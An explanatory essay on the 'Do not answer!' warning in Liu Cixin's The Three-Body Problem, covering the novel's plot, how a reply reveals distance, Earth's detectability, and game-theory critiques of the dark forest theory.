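# "Do not answer!": Liu Cixin's warning against replying to alien contact

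## What does the warning say, and what happens after it is sent?

In Liu Cixin's Chinese science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* (2008, English translation 2014), an alien picks up a radio message from Earth and secretly warns whoever sent it, "Do not answer!" An answer would give away Earth's position and bring an invasion, but the woman who reads the warning answers anyway.

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, means looking for signals or other signs of alien technology. The technology magazine New Atlas describes it as a passive search. METI, messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, means deliberately sending signals to possible aliens before anyone has detected any. The best-known example is the Arecibo message, sent from Puerto Rico on 16 November 1974 toward a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. Nadia Drake (2014), in *40 Years Ago, Earth Beamed Its First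 Postcard to the Stars*, calls it the first deliberate transmission to an alien civilization, though *Speaking Out to Outer Space*, an analysis of humanity's messages to aliens, starts its count in 1962. A reply is a transmission that answers a signal someone has already detected. The novel's central character sends an unprompted message in 1971 and a reply in 1979. The warning concerns only the reply, because the 1971 message can't be recalled.

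### Ye Wenjie and the message

Ye Wenjie is a young astrophysicist when the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies of the revolution, reaches her family. In 1967 she watches students beat her father, a physics professor, to death at a public denunciation where her mother has joined the accusers. Two years later she is working in the forests of Inner Mongolia, where a reporter introduces her to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on the damage done by pesticides. The reporter then gets into trouble for writing a letter to the leadership in Beijing and lets Ye take the blame, and she goes to prison. A paper she wrote as a student gets her out, because it interests two men from a secret military base called Red Coast, the political commissar Lei Zhicheng and the chief engineer Yang Weining. They fly her to the base, which is on a mountaintop.

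Red Coast transmits into space and listens for answers, but its signal is too weak to carry far. Ye comes to suspect that the Sun can act as an amplifier after she matches flares on Jupiter with disturbances from the Sun, always 16 minutes and 42 seconds apart. If she is right, a beam aimed at the Sun will leave it enormously strengthened. Lei forbids the experiment because the "red sun" is a symbol of Mao, which makes aiming a radio beam at the Sun politically unacceptable. In the autumn of 1971, Ye aims the beam at the Sun anyway, without telling the others in the room.

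Over the next eight years, according to LitCharts' study guide *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie marries Yang, mostly out of gratitude, and falls into a depression. She spends her nights alone in the monitoring room, watching noise cross the screen. She reads history and philosophy, which confirm her low opinion of people. Then one night the wave has a slightly different shape, and the computer rates the signal as easier to decipher than any before it.

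The decoded text begins "Do not answer! Do not answer!! Do not answer!!!" The sender describes himself as a pacifist in his own world. He says his people will not be able to find the source of Earth's signal unless someone on Earth replies, and that if someone does, they will find Earth and conquer it.

After the warning, Ye receives more text, from which she learns that the sender's planet, Trisolaris, is only about four light-years away and that its civilization has collapsed and started again many times. She reads everything and hides it in a secret file before replying. She then types a short message inviting the Trisolarans to come, saying that humanity can no longer solve its own problems. In the transmission room, with two sleepy men on duty, she turns the antenna toward the rising Sun and sends it. Then she faints, and when she wakes in the base hospital, a doctor tells her she is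 pregnant.

Ye soon kills two people to keep her reply secret. Lei has also read the warning, but he does not know that Ye has already answered it. He tells her that he will not prosecute, for the sake of her husband, Yang, and their unborn child. Ye thinks he wants the discovery for himself. According to LitCharts' account of her later confession, she tampers with a cable on 21 October 1979 so that Lei will climb down a cliff to inspect it. Yang unexpectedly goes along to help, and she cuts the rope holding both men. She tells her interrogator that she felt only calm.

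### Listener 1379

Liu does not show the Trisolaran side of the exchange until late in the book, when Ye reads messages that the Trisolarans had sent to their human allies. Everything the reader learns about the sender of the warning therefore comes from the Trisolarans' own account. Because the messages do not describe what Trisolarans look like, Ye pictures them as humanlike.

Trisolaris is a planet in a system of three suns whose movements nobody can predict. Life is bearable in Stable Eras, but in Chaotic Eras the planet freezes or burns, and its people survive by drying out their bodies and waiting for someone to soak them back to life. The state runs hundreds of listening posts, each with a single operator, to search for signals from other worlds. The posts shelter their operators in Chaotic Eras, but the operators may not leave in Stable Eras, so they miss the few pleasures of Trisolaran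 life. The unnamed operator at post 1379 is thinking about the loneliness of the universe when Ye's message from 1971 arrives.

He is first delighted at the thought of Earth's oceans and forests, but dread quickly follows. LitCharts gives several reasons for it. He will never see the planet himself, and he expects his own people to conquer and alter any world they find. Reporting the signal would also probably lead to his death, because the listening posts will then have served their purpose, he will lose his job, and the state dehydrates and burns people who have neither work nor a mate.

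The threat of death makes obedience worthless to him, but he does not send the warning to save himself, since sending it is a grave crime on Trisolaris and he can hardly expect to survive discovery. He knows that his government can tell the signal's direction but not how far away its source is, so he believes that one short transmission could save a whole world. It is "a singular chance to make his own humble life glow." His pity for Earth is hard to separate from his wish to have mattered, and Liu does not try very hard to separate them.

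When the princeps, the ruler of Trisolaris, finds out, he has the listener brought to him. The listener argues that the struggle to survive has emptied Trisolaran life of anything worth surviving for, leaving "no literature, no art, no pursuit of beauty and enjoyment." The princeps replies that Trisolaris once had free societies full of art, and they were the least likely to last. He says his people can have all of that again if they reach a planet with a steady sun. The listener doubts it, because he thinks their hardness is now fixed in their cells. Neither argument really defeats the other, since they address different questions, how a civilization survives and what makes it worth preserving, but the princeps has the fleet.

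The princeps spares the listener's life. His punishment is to live on knowing that the attempt to save Earth has failed. This is odd because the attempt has not failed yet, though the princeps intends to make sure it does. No reply has come, and nobody on Trisolaris knows where Earth is. But the princeps has the consul in charge of the posts burned, along with the 6,000 people who work under him.

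### The fleet and the reply

The Trisolarans set out because their suns could destroy their planet at any time, not because Ye invited them. Straight after the interrogation, the princeps orders the fleet to prepare for flight. It may have no exact destination, but he regards the voyage as a gamble worth taking.

The next chapter, which China Daily's *《三体》选读* (2015) prints in Chinese and English, takes place 85,000 Trisolaran hours later, or about 8.6 Earth years. The fleet, launched some six and a half years after the interrogation and the order to prepare, has been under way for 20,000 hours, or roughly two years. Its crews know the approximate direction of their target but not its distance. Ye's reply was already crossing space when the ships left, though nobody aboard could have known, and the princeps receives it half an hour before the meeting that opens the chapter. From the delay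 he works out that Earth lies at the nearest star, and he turns the fleet toward it.

His consuls are overjoyed, but he corrects them at once. The first messages from Earth included an outline of human history, and the science consul has noticed that human progress is accelerating. Humans took more than a hundred thousand years to get from hunting to farming, a few thousand more to reach industry, two hundred to reach the atomic age, and a few decades to reach the information age. Progress on Trisolaris has always been steady or slowing. The voyage will take four and a half million hours, around 450 Earth years, and by the time the fleet arrives humans will be far ahead. "This is not an expedition, but a funeral procession," the princeps tells them. The listener's warning has made things worse because it also showed Earth where Trisolaris is, and a stronger humanity might one day send its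 own fleet to remove the threat.

So the princeps sets out to stop human science. His main tool is the sophon, a proton that Trisolaran engineers turn into a computer and send to Earth to falsify the results of particle accelerators. He also observes that the reply came from "an Earth traitor", and where there is one there are probably others. Ye's reply therefore gives him unexpected help, because it is evidence that some humans will help the Trisolarans conquer Earth, which he could not have learned from the length of the delay.

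According to LitCharts, many Trisolarans later follow the listener in becoming pacifists, and the princeps responds by trying to control all information that arrives from Earth.

### Why Ye answers

Ye's reasons go back to Carson's *Silent Spring*, which describes ordinary, well-meaning use of pesticides as a catastrophe for other living things. Ye begins to wonder how much else that people consider normal is also evil. She concludes that humanity can no more reform itself than a person can leave the ground by pulling on their own hair. Murray Pratt's *“不要回答” (‘Bu Yao Hui Da’, “Do Not Answer”)* (2025) quotes the line that moral awakening "required a force outside the human race." She reaches this view years before she has any reason to think such a force exists.

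Her years at Red Coast give her no cause to change her mind. The Cold War is at its height, and a passage in LitCharts' *Ye Wenjie Character Analysis* describes submarines that each carry enough warheads to kill hundreds of millions while most people live "as if nothing was wrong." Below the base, loggers are stripping the mountain. Sadly, the listener risks everything for forests he can only imagine, and his warning reaches a woman who watches people cut down and burn forests every day.

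He writes as though any reader would want Earth left alone and would stay silent to avoid conquest. Ye, however, wants somebody to intervene. Before the message came, she had no evidence of any outside power, and certainly not of one close by and strong enough to take over a planet. Now a witness from that power has told her that it exists, what it would do, and that a single reply will bring it. Every fact he offers to deter her gives her a reason to reply. He could hardly have left those facts out, though, because a curious scientist would have little reason to obey an unexplained order to stay silent.

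Pratt finds Ye's reply logical and thinks it also comes "from a place of care" for the planet. LitCharts puts more weight on injury: her father's death affects how she sees everything afterwards, and she does to humanity what her family did to him. The novel supports both readings. But even if humans need an outside force, as Ye believes, it does not follow that the Trisolarans are the right one. Under interrogation she explains that a civilization able to travel between stars must have advanced morally as well as scientifically. The only Trisolaran she had heard from had told her otherwise, but she believed him only about his people's power and disregarded what he said about their intentions.

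Ye also replies in both screen versions that Pratt compares with the novel, Tencent's Chinese series of 2023 and Netflix's English-language series of 2024. Netflix changes what comes before the reply. According to Drew Tewksbury's *3 Body Problem Episode 2 Recap* (2024), Ye has already met one of her father's killers, who is unrepentant, when the warning arrives. In the book she faces the killers only after she has sent her reply and murdered Lei and her husband. The new order makes the reply easier to understand, because she has just been hurt. Liu's Ye has had eight quiet years to think it over, which makes her choice colder and, I think, more disturbing.

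A faction of her own organization that wants humanity destroyed takes over contact with Trisolaris and shuts her out. "I started the fire, but I couldn't control how it burnt," she says in LitCharts' account of her interrogation. The Trisolarans show no interest in the reform she hoped for. Their first message to humans outside her organization is "You're bugs!", which flashes before the eyes of the officers organizing Earth's defence.

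## Would silence have kept Earth hidden?

The listener's warning assumes that anyone who picks up a single radio signal can work out its direction but not its distance. Because radio waves travel in a straight line, the Trisolarans know Earth's direction before Ye replies. Pratt compares Ye's first transmission to an "anonymous message in a bottle", but a bottle drifts, so whoever finds it can't tell where it came from.

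### How a reply gives the distance

Listeners can't work out a transmitter's distance from its brightness alone. A signal of power W that spreads over a sphere of radius R arrives with strength W/(4πR²). Listeners can measure that strength, but they don't know W or R. A transmitter forty light-years away appears exactly as bright as one four light-years away with a hundredth of the power.

A reply gets round this because the speed of light is fixed. Suppose the listener sends his warning and an answer comes back after a time T. Part of T is the delay while somebody on Earth reads the warning and responds. The rest is travel time, half of it in each direction, so the distance is

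d = c(T − delay)/2

where c is the speed of light, or one light-year per year.

In Liu's novel, the reply reaches the princeps about 8.6 Earth years after the interrogation. Ye answers within hours, so the signals spend nearly all of that time in transit, and the distance d is about 4.3 light-years. The real Alpha Centauri is a little under 4.4 light-years away, so a round trip at light speed would take about 8.7 years. The earlier exchange is slightly too fast, because the eight years between Ye's first message and the warning would put Trisolaris only four light-years away. At the real distance, the warning would have arrived in mid-1980, not 1979.

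The princeps can't know how long Ye took to answer, but he can still work out Earth's maximum distance. If her reply arrived a time T after the warning was sent, Earth is at most cT/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Any delay before she answered means that Earth is closer than that.

### The nearest star on the line

The weak point is the idea that knowing a signal's direction is useless without knowing its distance. Suppose the Trisolarans know the direction to within 0.01 radian, a bit more than half a degree. They then have to search a cone with a volume of about (π/3)θ²R³, where θ is that angle and R is the search distance. Out to 1,000 light-years, the cone covers roughly 105,000 cubic light-years and, at about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, contains around 420 stars.

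Nearly all of those stars are far away, because the volume grows with the cube of the distance. Half of them lie beyond 790 light-years. The expected number closer to Alpha Centauri than the Sun is comes to about 0.00004, and a searcher would have to look out to about 130 light-years before expecting to find one star by chance. Anyone at Alpha Centauri who checked the nearest star on the line first would find us straight away.

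The result does not depend much on the exact density of stars. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) cites 128 known systems of stars or brown dwarfs within about 23 light-years of the Sun, or 0.0026 systems per cubic light-year. Using that density lowers the estimate from 420 to about 270. An antenna with a narrower beam would lower it far more. The largest dishes in NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft, have a beam only 0.038 degrees wide at the higher of their two main frequencies. Out to 1,000 light-years, that beam would contain about half a star on average, not counting the Sun.

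Even a very poor bearing would not save Earth, because the Sun is the nearest star to Alpha Centauri outside that system. The novel therefore has to assume either that the Trisolarans can't tell whether a nearby star has a planet with life, or that they won't stake their fleet on a guess. The princeps undermines the second assumption by sending the fleet before he is sure of the target. A fleet that stayed within 0.01 radian of the right line would pass within about 2,800 Earth-Sun distances of the Sun, which would be by far the brightest star in the sky from there.

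The listener doesn't know that Earth is about as near as a sender could be. If the message had come from a typical star in the cone, hundreds of light-years away, his advice would have been very good. The fleet covers about one light-year per century, so it would need some 80,000 years to reach a target 790 light-years away, and it would have hundreds of wrong stars to try on the way. Silence protects a distant sender much better than one as close as Earth.

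### Is Earth already visible?

Astronomers have a similar argument about the real Earth. Many people who want to send messages to aliens think it is too late to hide. Douglas Vakoch, the founder of METI International, a group that researches such messages, says in Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017) that a civilization only slightly ahead of ours could pick up *I Love Lucy*. The astronomer Seth Shostak estimated in 2010 that our earliest broadcasts had already reached around 15,000 star systems. He thought an antenna the size of Chicago could detect our leakage, the radio energy that escapes into space by accident, from a few hundred light-years away. He also thought aliens who could threaten us could probably build a telescope able to detect our city lights.

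Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, describes things other than broadcasts that could reveal Earth. Astronomers use powerful radar to study planets and asteroids, and Cold War radars swept the sky every day. Industry has added chlorofluorocarbons and other pollutants to the air. The air also contains oxygen and ozone, which can be signs of life and would be there even if no one had built a radio.

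John Billingham, who had led NASA's SETI programme, and the physicist James Benford did the calculations for radio and reached the opposite view. Their 2011 paper, *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, examined the Cosmic Call, a message that a 70-metre dish in Crimea sent toward several stars in 1999. At the slower of its two data rates, 100 bits per second, aliens with a dish like the one that sent it could read its contents from up to 3 light-years away, which is less than the distance to any star but the Sun. With an array on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory then being planned, they could read it from up to 19 light-years away, but the nearest target was 32 light-years away.

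The 19 light-years, which Nautilus repeats for an array with one square kilometre of collecting area, is the range for reading the message, so it is weaker evidence about whether Earth is hidden. An invader could learn Earth's direction by detecting the signal without reading it. Billingham and Benford also calculated how far away the same message could be detected as energy alone if the receiver added up four hours of signal. That range is 108 light-years for the Crimean dish and 648 for the large array, and all the target stars are well inside both.

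Those figures describe the technology of about 2010. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer and broader set. It calculates how far away a copy of our civilization could detect us with the instruments of 2024, plus a few already in development. The last column of the table compares these ranges with the distance to Alpha Centauri.

| Sign of Earth | Greatest range in light-years | Detectable from Alpha Centauri? |
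|---|---:|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 | Yes, if the beam points there |
| Deep Space Network | 65 | Yes, if the beam points there |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air | 5.7 | Yes |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 | Just out of range |
| City lights | 0.036 | No |

The top figure is the distance at which a signal from the radar at Arecibo, the strongest radio transmitter anyone has built, would still be detectable on arrival. But a pulse sent in 1974, the year of the Arecibo message, has travelled only about 52 light-years so far, and the telescope collapsed in 2020.

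Aliens outside the beam would also miss a transmission, however long its range. Fan and colleagues examined Deep Space Network schedules from 2005 to 2024 and found that its transmissions had covered about 15% of the sky. Most followed the plane in which the planets orbit, because the spacecraft are there. The beams covered 84% of the sky within five degrees of that plane at least once, but less than 3% of the sky elsewhere. Alpha Centauri is about 43 degrees from that plane, so the beams have most likely missed it. Fan and colleagues also estimate a range of about 23 light-years, which is shorter than Sheikh and colleagues' estimate because it assumes a typical 20-kilowatt transmission and an existing telescope, while Sheikh and colleagues assume 400 kilowatts and a future array.

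Phone masts radiate constantly and over much of the sky. The figure for them builds on *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur, 2023). When astronomers first studied Earth's leakage in the 1970s, military radar and television stations stood out most, and mobile networks did not exist. The growth of these networks counts, at least for now, against the claim often made by opponents of messaging that Earth is going quiet as communications move to cables and narrow satellite links. The range of a radio search grows with the square root of the receiver's sensitivity, so an array about a fifth more sensitive than the one Sheikh and colleagues assume would pick up the phone network from Alpha Centauri.

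The nitrogen dioxide figure is the most relevant to the novel. It assumes 300 hours of observation with a planned six-metre space telescope, a cloudless Earth, and pollution at its peak, which came in 1980, the year after Ye's reply. The level has since fallen by half or more, so the range for today's air would be shorter. Still, the Trisolarans can turn a proton into a computer, so they could surely build a six-metre telescope. If they had pointed one at the Sun, they could have found signs of industry on Earth without Ye's reply.

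City lights are a much poorer clue than Shostak suggests, at least for observers like us. The same kind of telescope could detect them only out to about 2,300 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is still within the Sun's cloud of comets. Shostak was imagining aliens with far better instruments than ours. Sheikh and colleagues deliberately exclude such instruments, so their numbers can't settle whether those aliens could see our cities.

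Both sides are therefore partly right. A nearby civilisation with equipment only a little better than ours could detect signs of technology on Earth if it looked in the right place, but our television broadcasts are not readable across the galaxy.

### What a reply would add

The two sides often argue about different things because "detecting Earth" can mean finding life, finding technology or receiving a message, and a reply adds something different in each case.

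Aliens who found life on Earth would already know its location, since they would be observing a particular planet and could measure the distance to its star themselves. But they might not be sure what they had found. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, describe the same problem for astronomers on Earth, who have reported possible traces of dimethyl sulfide on the planet K2-18b. On Earth that gas comes overwhelmingly from marine life, but chemical processes without life may also produce it. Even clear proof of life would not show that a planet had intelligent life, since Earth's air carried signs of life for billions of years before humans existed. A reply from Earth would confirm both that the planet has life and that some of it is intelligent.

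Aliens who found our technology would know that somebody had built it, but perhaps not that the builders were still alive or listening. A reply would show that people on Earth had received a particular message, understood at least part of it and chosen to respond. Cortellesi places signs of life, signs of technology and deliberate messages on a continuum and calls the difference between them "one of degree, not kind." That seems right about revealing Earth's location, but aliens couldn't learn from nitrogen dioxide in Earth's atmosphere whether humans are willing to talk or what they want.

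Aliens who are trying to receive a message are much more likely to notice and read a reply than an unprompted message, even if both come from the same transmitter and are equally strong. Billingham and Benford point out that to receive an unprompted message, the aliens must be watching our small patch of sky at the right time, then guess the data rate and work out how the signal encodes its ones and zeros. A reply avoids most of these difficulties because its sender knows where to aim and can copy the frequency and format of the signal that came in, and the other side has good reason to be watching.

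Unusually, the Trisolarans receive a message they can read before they have found any other sign of Earth, so they know about human history but not how far away the planet is. This is why Ye's reply matters so much in the novel. A reply would tell aliens who had already found Earth with a telescope almost nothing about where we are, and its risks would come from what it told them about us.

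## Does the warning fit the dark forest theory of the sequels?

The listener warns Earth only about his own civilization. In *The Dark Forest* (2008, English translation 2015), the second novel of the trilogy, Liu sets out a theory in which every civilization is a danger to every other. The warning and the theory both support staying silent, but for different reasons, and the theory does not easily explain why anyone would send such a warning.

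### From two axioms to a dark forest

In the prologue of *The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015), Ye Wenjie runs into Luo Ji, an astronomer who now teaches sociology, at her daughter's grave. She suggests that he take up "cosmic sociology", the study of how civilizations behave toward one another. She expects it to be simpler than ordinary sociology because distance hides the disorder inside each civilization, so that each appears as a point, like a star. Her first axiom is that survival is a civilization's primary need. Her second is that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Luo will also need two concepts, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but she has no time to explain them and leaves him to work them out.

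The axioms give civilizations a reason to compete, since matter is limited and one civilization's growth must eventually leave less for others. But competition doesn't have to mean killing strangers on sight. Two civilizations might agree to share, or live so far apart that they never interfere with each other.

The chain of suspicion makes agreement difficult. Zhang (2024) describes it in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*. Civilization A can't tell whether B is benevolent, whether B thinks A is benevolent, whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent, and so on. Two peaceful civilizations can therefore each fear an attack that the other would make only out of fear. In a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *The Dark Forest*, Luo says that on Earth the chain runs only "a level or two" before people settle their doubts by talking. Between stars, asking one question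 and getting an answer can take centuries.

If technology can leap forward in less time than a ship needs to cross between stars, even a weak civilization may become dangerous to a strong one before the strong one can react. The princeps reasons this way in the first novel, when he predicts that humans will surpass his fleet's technology before it arrives.

Luo concludes that a civilization should hide, and should destroy any other it finds. He compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters. Luo says that when a hunter comes across another living thing, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them" (reprinted in LitCharts' *Communication, Cooperation, and Fear Theme Analysis*). He also offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common.

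Liu gives Luo two pieces of evidence for his theory. Luo broadcasts the position of a distant star, and many years later somebody destroys it. Then the crews of five human warships fleeing the Trisolarans turn on each other because their officers realize there aren't enough supplies for everyone. Luo celebrates the news as proof, though it fits his theory less well than he thinks. The crews belong to one species and can talk without delay, which by his own account should have settled their suspicions. Scarce supplies and the advantage of shooting first were enough to make them fight anyway.

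### Deterrence by exposure

If unknown hunters destroy any star whose position becomes public, even a weak civilization can threaten a strong one by publishing its address. The Trisolarans see the danger and send a probe that stops the Sun from amplifying radio messages. Luo works around the blockage through a defence project that places hydrogen bombs around the solar system. Officially, the bombs will spread clouds that show the tracks of approaching probes. He has arranged them so that their explosions will also turn the Sun into a beacon that gives the position of Trisolaris relative to 29 surrounding stars.

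He then goes to Ye's grave, points a pistol at his heart and tells the Trisolarans that the bombs will go off if it stops beating. He gives them thirty seconds. They agree to turn their fleet away and stop blocking the Sun, and they admit that they already knew the universe was a dark forest.

The broadcast would expose Earth too, so this is a threat of mutual destruction, like nuclear deterrence. The threat works only if the Trisolarans believe that the person holding the switch would use it. Zhang recounts that in *Death's End*, the third novel, they put Luo's "degree of deterrence" at about 90 per cent and his successor Cheng Xin's at 10 per cent. They attack as soon as she takes over, and she does not press the button. Humans aboard a distant ship broadcast the position of Trisolaris anyway. Another civilization then destroys Trisolaris, and the solar system is eventually destroyed as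 well.

The listener's warning failed to keep Earth hidden, but it began the exchange from which humans first learned where Trisolaris was. Luo needed that knowledge to make his threat, which was the only weapon that worked.

### Where the warning and the theory part

The Trisolaran state behaves much as the theory predicts, since it listens for other civilizations and treats one unauthorized transmission as a disaster. The listener who sends the warning agrees that a civilization endangers itself by revealing its position.

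His reason is different, though. A dark forest strike removes a possible future threat, and the attacker has no use for what it destroys. The Trisolarans need a planet with a steady sun, so they would come even if they were certain humans would always be harmless. Destroying the Sun from a distance would ruin what they want. They start to fear human progress only after ordering the fleet to prepare.

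The warning is also more hopeful than the theory, because the listener believes that Earth can still save itself after its first message. In a dark forest, other hunters might have heard that message too, since the Sun sent it out in all directions. Any civilization with receivers at two different stars could find Earth where the two bearings cross, without waiting for a reply.

The larger difficulty is that the listener acts against his own government. Zhang compares Luo's cosmic sociology with neorealism, a theory of international relations in which the internal politics of states matter little because all states seek survival in a world without a government. "They're all identical," Luo says of civilizations. But the two most important messages in the first novel, the listener's warning and Ye's reply, come from individuals with access to a transmitter who defy their own side. It is odd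 that Ye, of all people, proposes a science that treats civilizations as points.

A defender of the theory could rightly answer that one kind alien is no protection if his government still sends the fleet, as it does in the novel. But dissent also undermines the advice to hide, because a civilization can't guarantee its silence if one unhappy astronomer can break it.

### Why believe a stranger's warning?

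Ye has only an anonymous text from someone she can't question or check. The chain of suspicion implies that she should give it little weight, since an enemy can write anything a friend can. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026), a formal reconstruction of Luo's argument, describes one solution, which economists call costly signalling. A signal can prove goodwill if a friendly sender loses no more by sending it than trust is worth to them, and a hostile sender would lose at least that much. The listener commits a crime by sending the warning and loses a great deal for it, but Ye can't see his loss when the warning arrives.

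His request is better evidence of his honesty, because anyone trying to locate Earth would want a reply, and he asks her not to send one. It isn't proof, though, because a hostile civilization that already knew Earth's position might want humans to keep quiet so that no rival found them first.

She would not have to trust him to take his advice, however. Let p be the chance that the warning is true, L the loss from an invasion, and B the benefit of contact if the warning is false. Silence is the better choice when

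pL > (1 − p)B

If an invasion would be 1,000 times as bad as contact would be good, about a one-in-a-thousand chance of invasion is enough reason not to reply. Ye replies because she wants the invasion, which is a loss in this calculation.

The prologue makes the question of trust stranger because the Trisolarans struggle to understand deception. Mike Evans, a leader of their human allies, talks with them through a sophon. They tell him that they had taken "think" and "say" for synonyms, since their brains give off waves that others can read from a considerable distance. When Evans tells them about a wolf that dresses up as a grandmother to get into a house and eat the children, they can't follow the story. They object that if the wolf spoke to the children, the children would have known what it wanted. They also have trouble with the word "lying." According to LitCharts, once they understand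 that humans can deceive, they tell Evans that they are afraid of humanity and break off contact.

A chain of suspicion could hardly start between two Trisolarans in the same room, since each can see the other's thoughts. A warning from one of them deserves more trust than the same words from a human, because its author has had almost no practice in deceit. But he typed the message, and typed words don't display the thoughts behind them. Ye knew nothing of this in 1979, and Evans has only the Trisolarans' word for it. The visibility of their thoughts may also explain why the warning came from someone who worked alone, since colleagues nearby would have seen his plan.

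### The listener returns

The listener who warned Earth reappears on the last pages of *The Dark Forest*, about 250 years after his warning, according to LitCharts. Five years after the truce, he speaks to Luo through a sophon. The night before, Luo had said in a speech that humans failed to recognize the dark forest because of their capacity for love. The listener objects to Luo's claim that only humans have this capacity. He says Trisolarans can love too, but they suppressed it because it did not seem to help them survive.

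The listener suggests that "seeds of love" may exist elsewhere in the universe and that the two civilizations should help them grow. Luo calls this "a goal worth taking risks for." Someone who put survival above everything else could not agree, because no other goal would justify risking it. The listener is the right character to propose this because he has already taken such a risk.

LitCharts reads the ending as an argument that communication can lead to cooperation. It can, but these two civilizations begin to negotiate only after Luo threatens to destroy them both, and in the third novel the peace ends when the threat stops being believable.

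### Does it pay to strike first?

The economist Noah Smith objects much more to the killing in Liu's theory than to the hiding. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, finds it sensible that aliens might stay quiet for fear of a murderous civilization, and points out that the astronomer and novelist David Brin and other writers had suggested this before Liu. Brin surveyed such explanations in a 1983 paper on what he called the Great Silence. Liu goes further and makes murder the rational policy for everyone, or as Smith puts it, tells you to become "Space Hitler" instead of just fearing him.

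In Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), a character compares Earth to a lost infant whose crying draws wolves. *Where to Search For Life* (2026) also credits Bear, along with Renmore (1976) and Murray Leinster (1945), who both wrote before Brin's paper. In Leinster's story *First Contact*, a human ship and an alien ship meet in deep space, and neither crew dares go home in case the other follows. The crews solve the problem by swapping ships after removing anything that could show the way home.

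Smith also doubts that the forest is dark. Space is mostly transparent, and civilizations far ahead of ours could build enormous telescopes or send probes. If they wanted to kill everyone, he argues, they would inspect every star and would have found us by now. One reply is that signs of industry on Earth are only about two centuries old. Those signs had to reach the attackers first, so even an attack at the speed of light could have arrived by now only from within about 100 light-years. But this reply fails if hunters destroy any planet with life as a precaution, which the possibility of a technological explosion seems to give them reason to do. Such hunters would have had billions of years to notice the oxygen in Earth's air, yet they have not destroyed Earth.

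Even if hunters can see their targets, they have to decide whether shooting is worth it. Let q be the chance that a newly found civilization will become a threat, L the loss it would then cause, c the cost of a strike, and r the expected loss from exposing oneself by striking. If strikes always work, a civilization should strike when

qL > c + r

Suppose q is 0.01, L is 1,000 and c is 1, so the left side is 10. If nobody can trace the strike, r is 0 and the civilization should strike. If r is 20, the right side is 21 and it should hold back. The answer changes at r = 9.

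Someone who takes the first axiom literally might say that 1,000 is far too small a figure for the end of a civilization. Raising it doesn't settle the matter, because the attacker risks the same loss. If e is the chance that a strike leads somebody else to destroy the attacker, then r = eL, and dividing by L gives

q > c/L + e

As L grows, the cost of the weapon stops mattering, and the choice depends only on whether q is larger than e. In the example, an r of 20 means that e is 0.02, twice as large as q. Luo explains why q is never zero, but he would also have to show that e is smaller than q, which is hard if the forest is as full of hidden hunters as he says. A hunter might lower the risk by firing from a ship far from home.

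### What the game theorists find

Some published work supports Luo, at least when only two civilizations are involved. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) applies a Cold War model to first contact and finds that mutual fear can push both sides into a war that neither wants, known as a Hobbesian trap. In this model, attacking is the safer choice for a player who can't tell what the other will do.

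Ou finds that the two axioms lead to a dark forest only under certain conditions. Peace can last if civilizations can verify intentions, enforce treaties, defend themselves easily or talk without long delays. The chain of suspicion doesn't always end in certainty of attack either. Suppose that 10% of civilizations attack no matter what, and that 70% of strikes succeed. A peaceful civilization then gains by striking first only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above roughly 30%. If all the peaceful ones know this, none of them strikes and the chain stops. If they all expect the others to strike, they all strike, and that outcome is stable too. With these numbers, striking is the safer choice for a civilization that has no idea which outcome to expect, and it remains so as long as more than 45% of strikes succeed.

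Ou also ran simulations, which give Luo mixed support. In one, with those same percentages, new civilizations copied the habits of survivors, and unprovoked strikes by peaceful civilizations almost died out. Most victims had not noticed their attacker, so killing them prevented few attacks and risked exposing the attacker. In another, civilizations grew and reasoned about what to do. Those that were not hostile struck 68% of the civilizations they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1% of their equals. Earth's position in 1979 was uncomfortably close to that of the smaller civilizations, though the result depends on the strong losing very little by striking.

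Other researchers consider who else might be watching. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, draws on the Cold War to argue that even irrationally aggressive civilizations can probably be deterred. A planet that has just been destroyed can't retaliate, so the deterrent has to come from witnesses, who may not exist or may not care. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reason that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many more exist and that something keeps them from attacking each other. If both sides drew this conclusion, they could avoid the trap. But the paper doesn't identify what prevents these attacks, and both sides would have to reach the same conclusion without talking.

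In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau (2026) model several of the novels' conflicts as games. One problem they consider is that every hunter may want a newcomer dead but prefer that another hunter take the shot.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume all the players are known, though no real civilization could be sure that it had found all its neighbours. In one example, a civilization faces a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. Over three time steps, it can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, provided nobody else acts. Striking is certain to be the better choice only if the civilization puts the chance that an unseen party will act at 44.5% or less. Above that, some beliefs about the unseen party favour doing nothing,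 because it might punish a striker or help a civilization that held its fire. Over two hundred further steps, the limit falls to 3.9%.

Most of that fall comes from the possibility of help. If unseen parties never help anyone, the limit over two hundred steps is 47.4%. The listener is a small example of the helpers that most models leave out. However, Dam's result doesn't support pacifism, because the same uncertainty weakens advice to hold back. In another example, a strike attracts a weak attacker, which leads a much stronger one to look elsewhere, so the civilization that struck survives longer.

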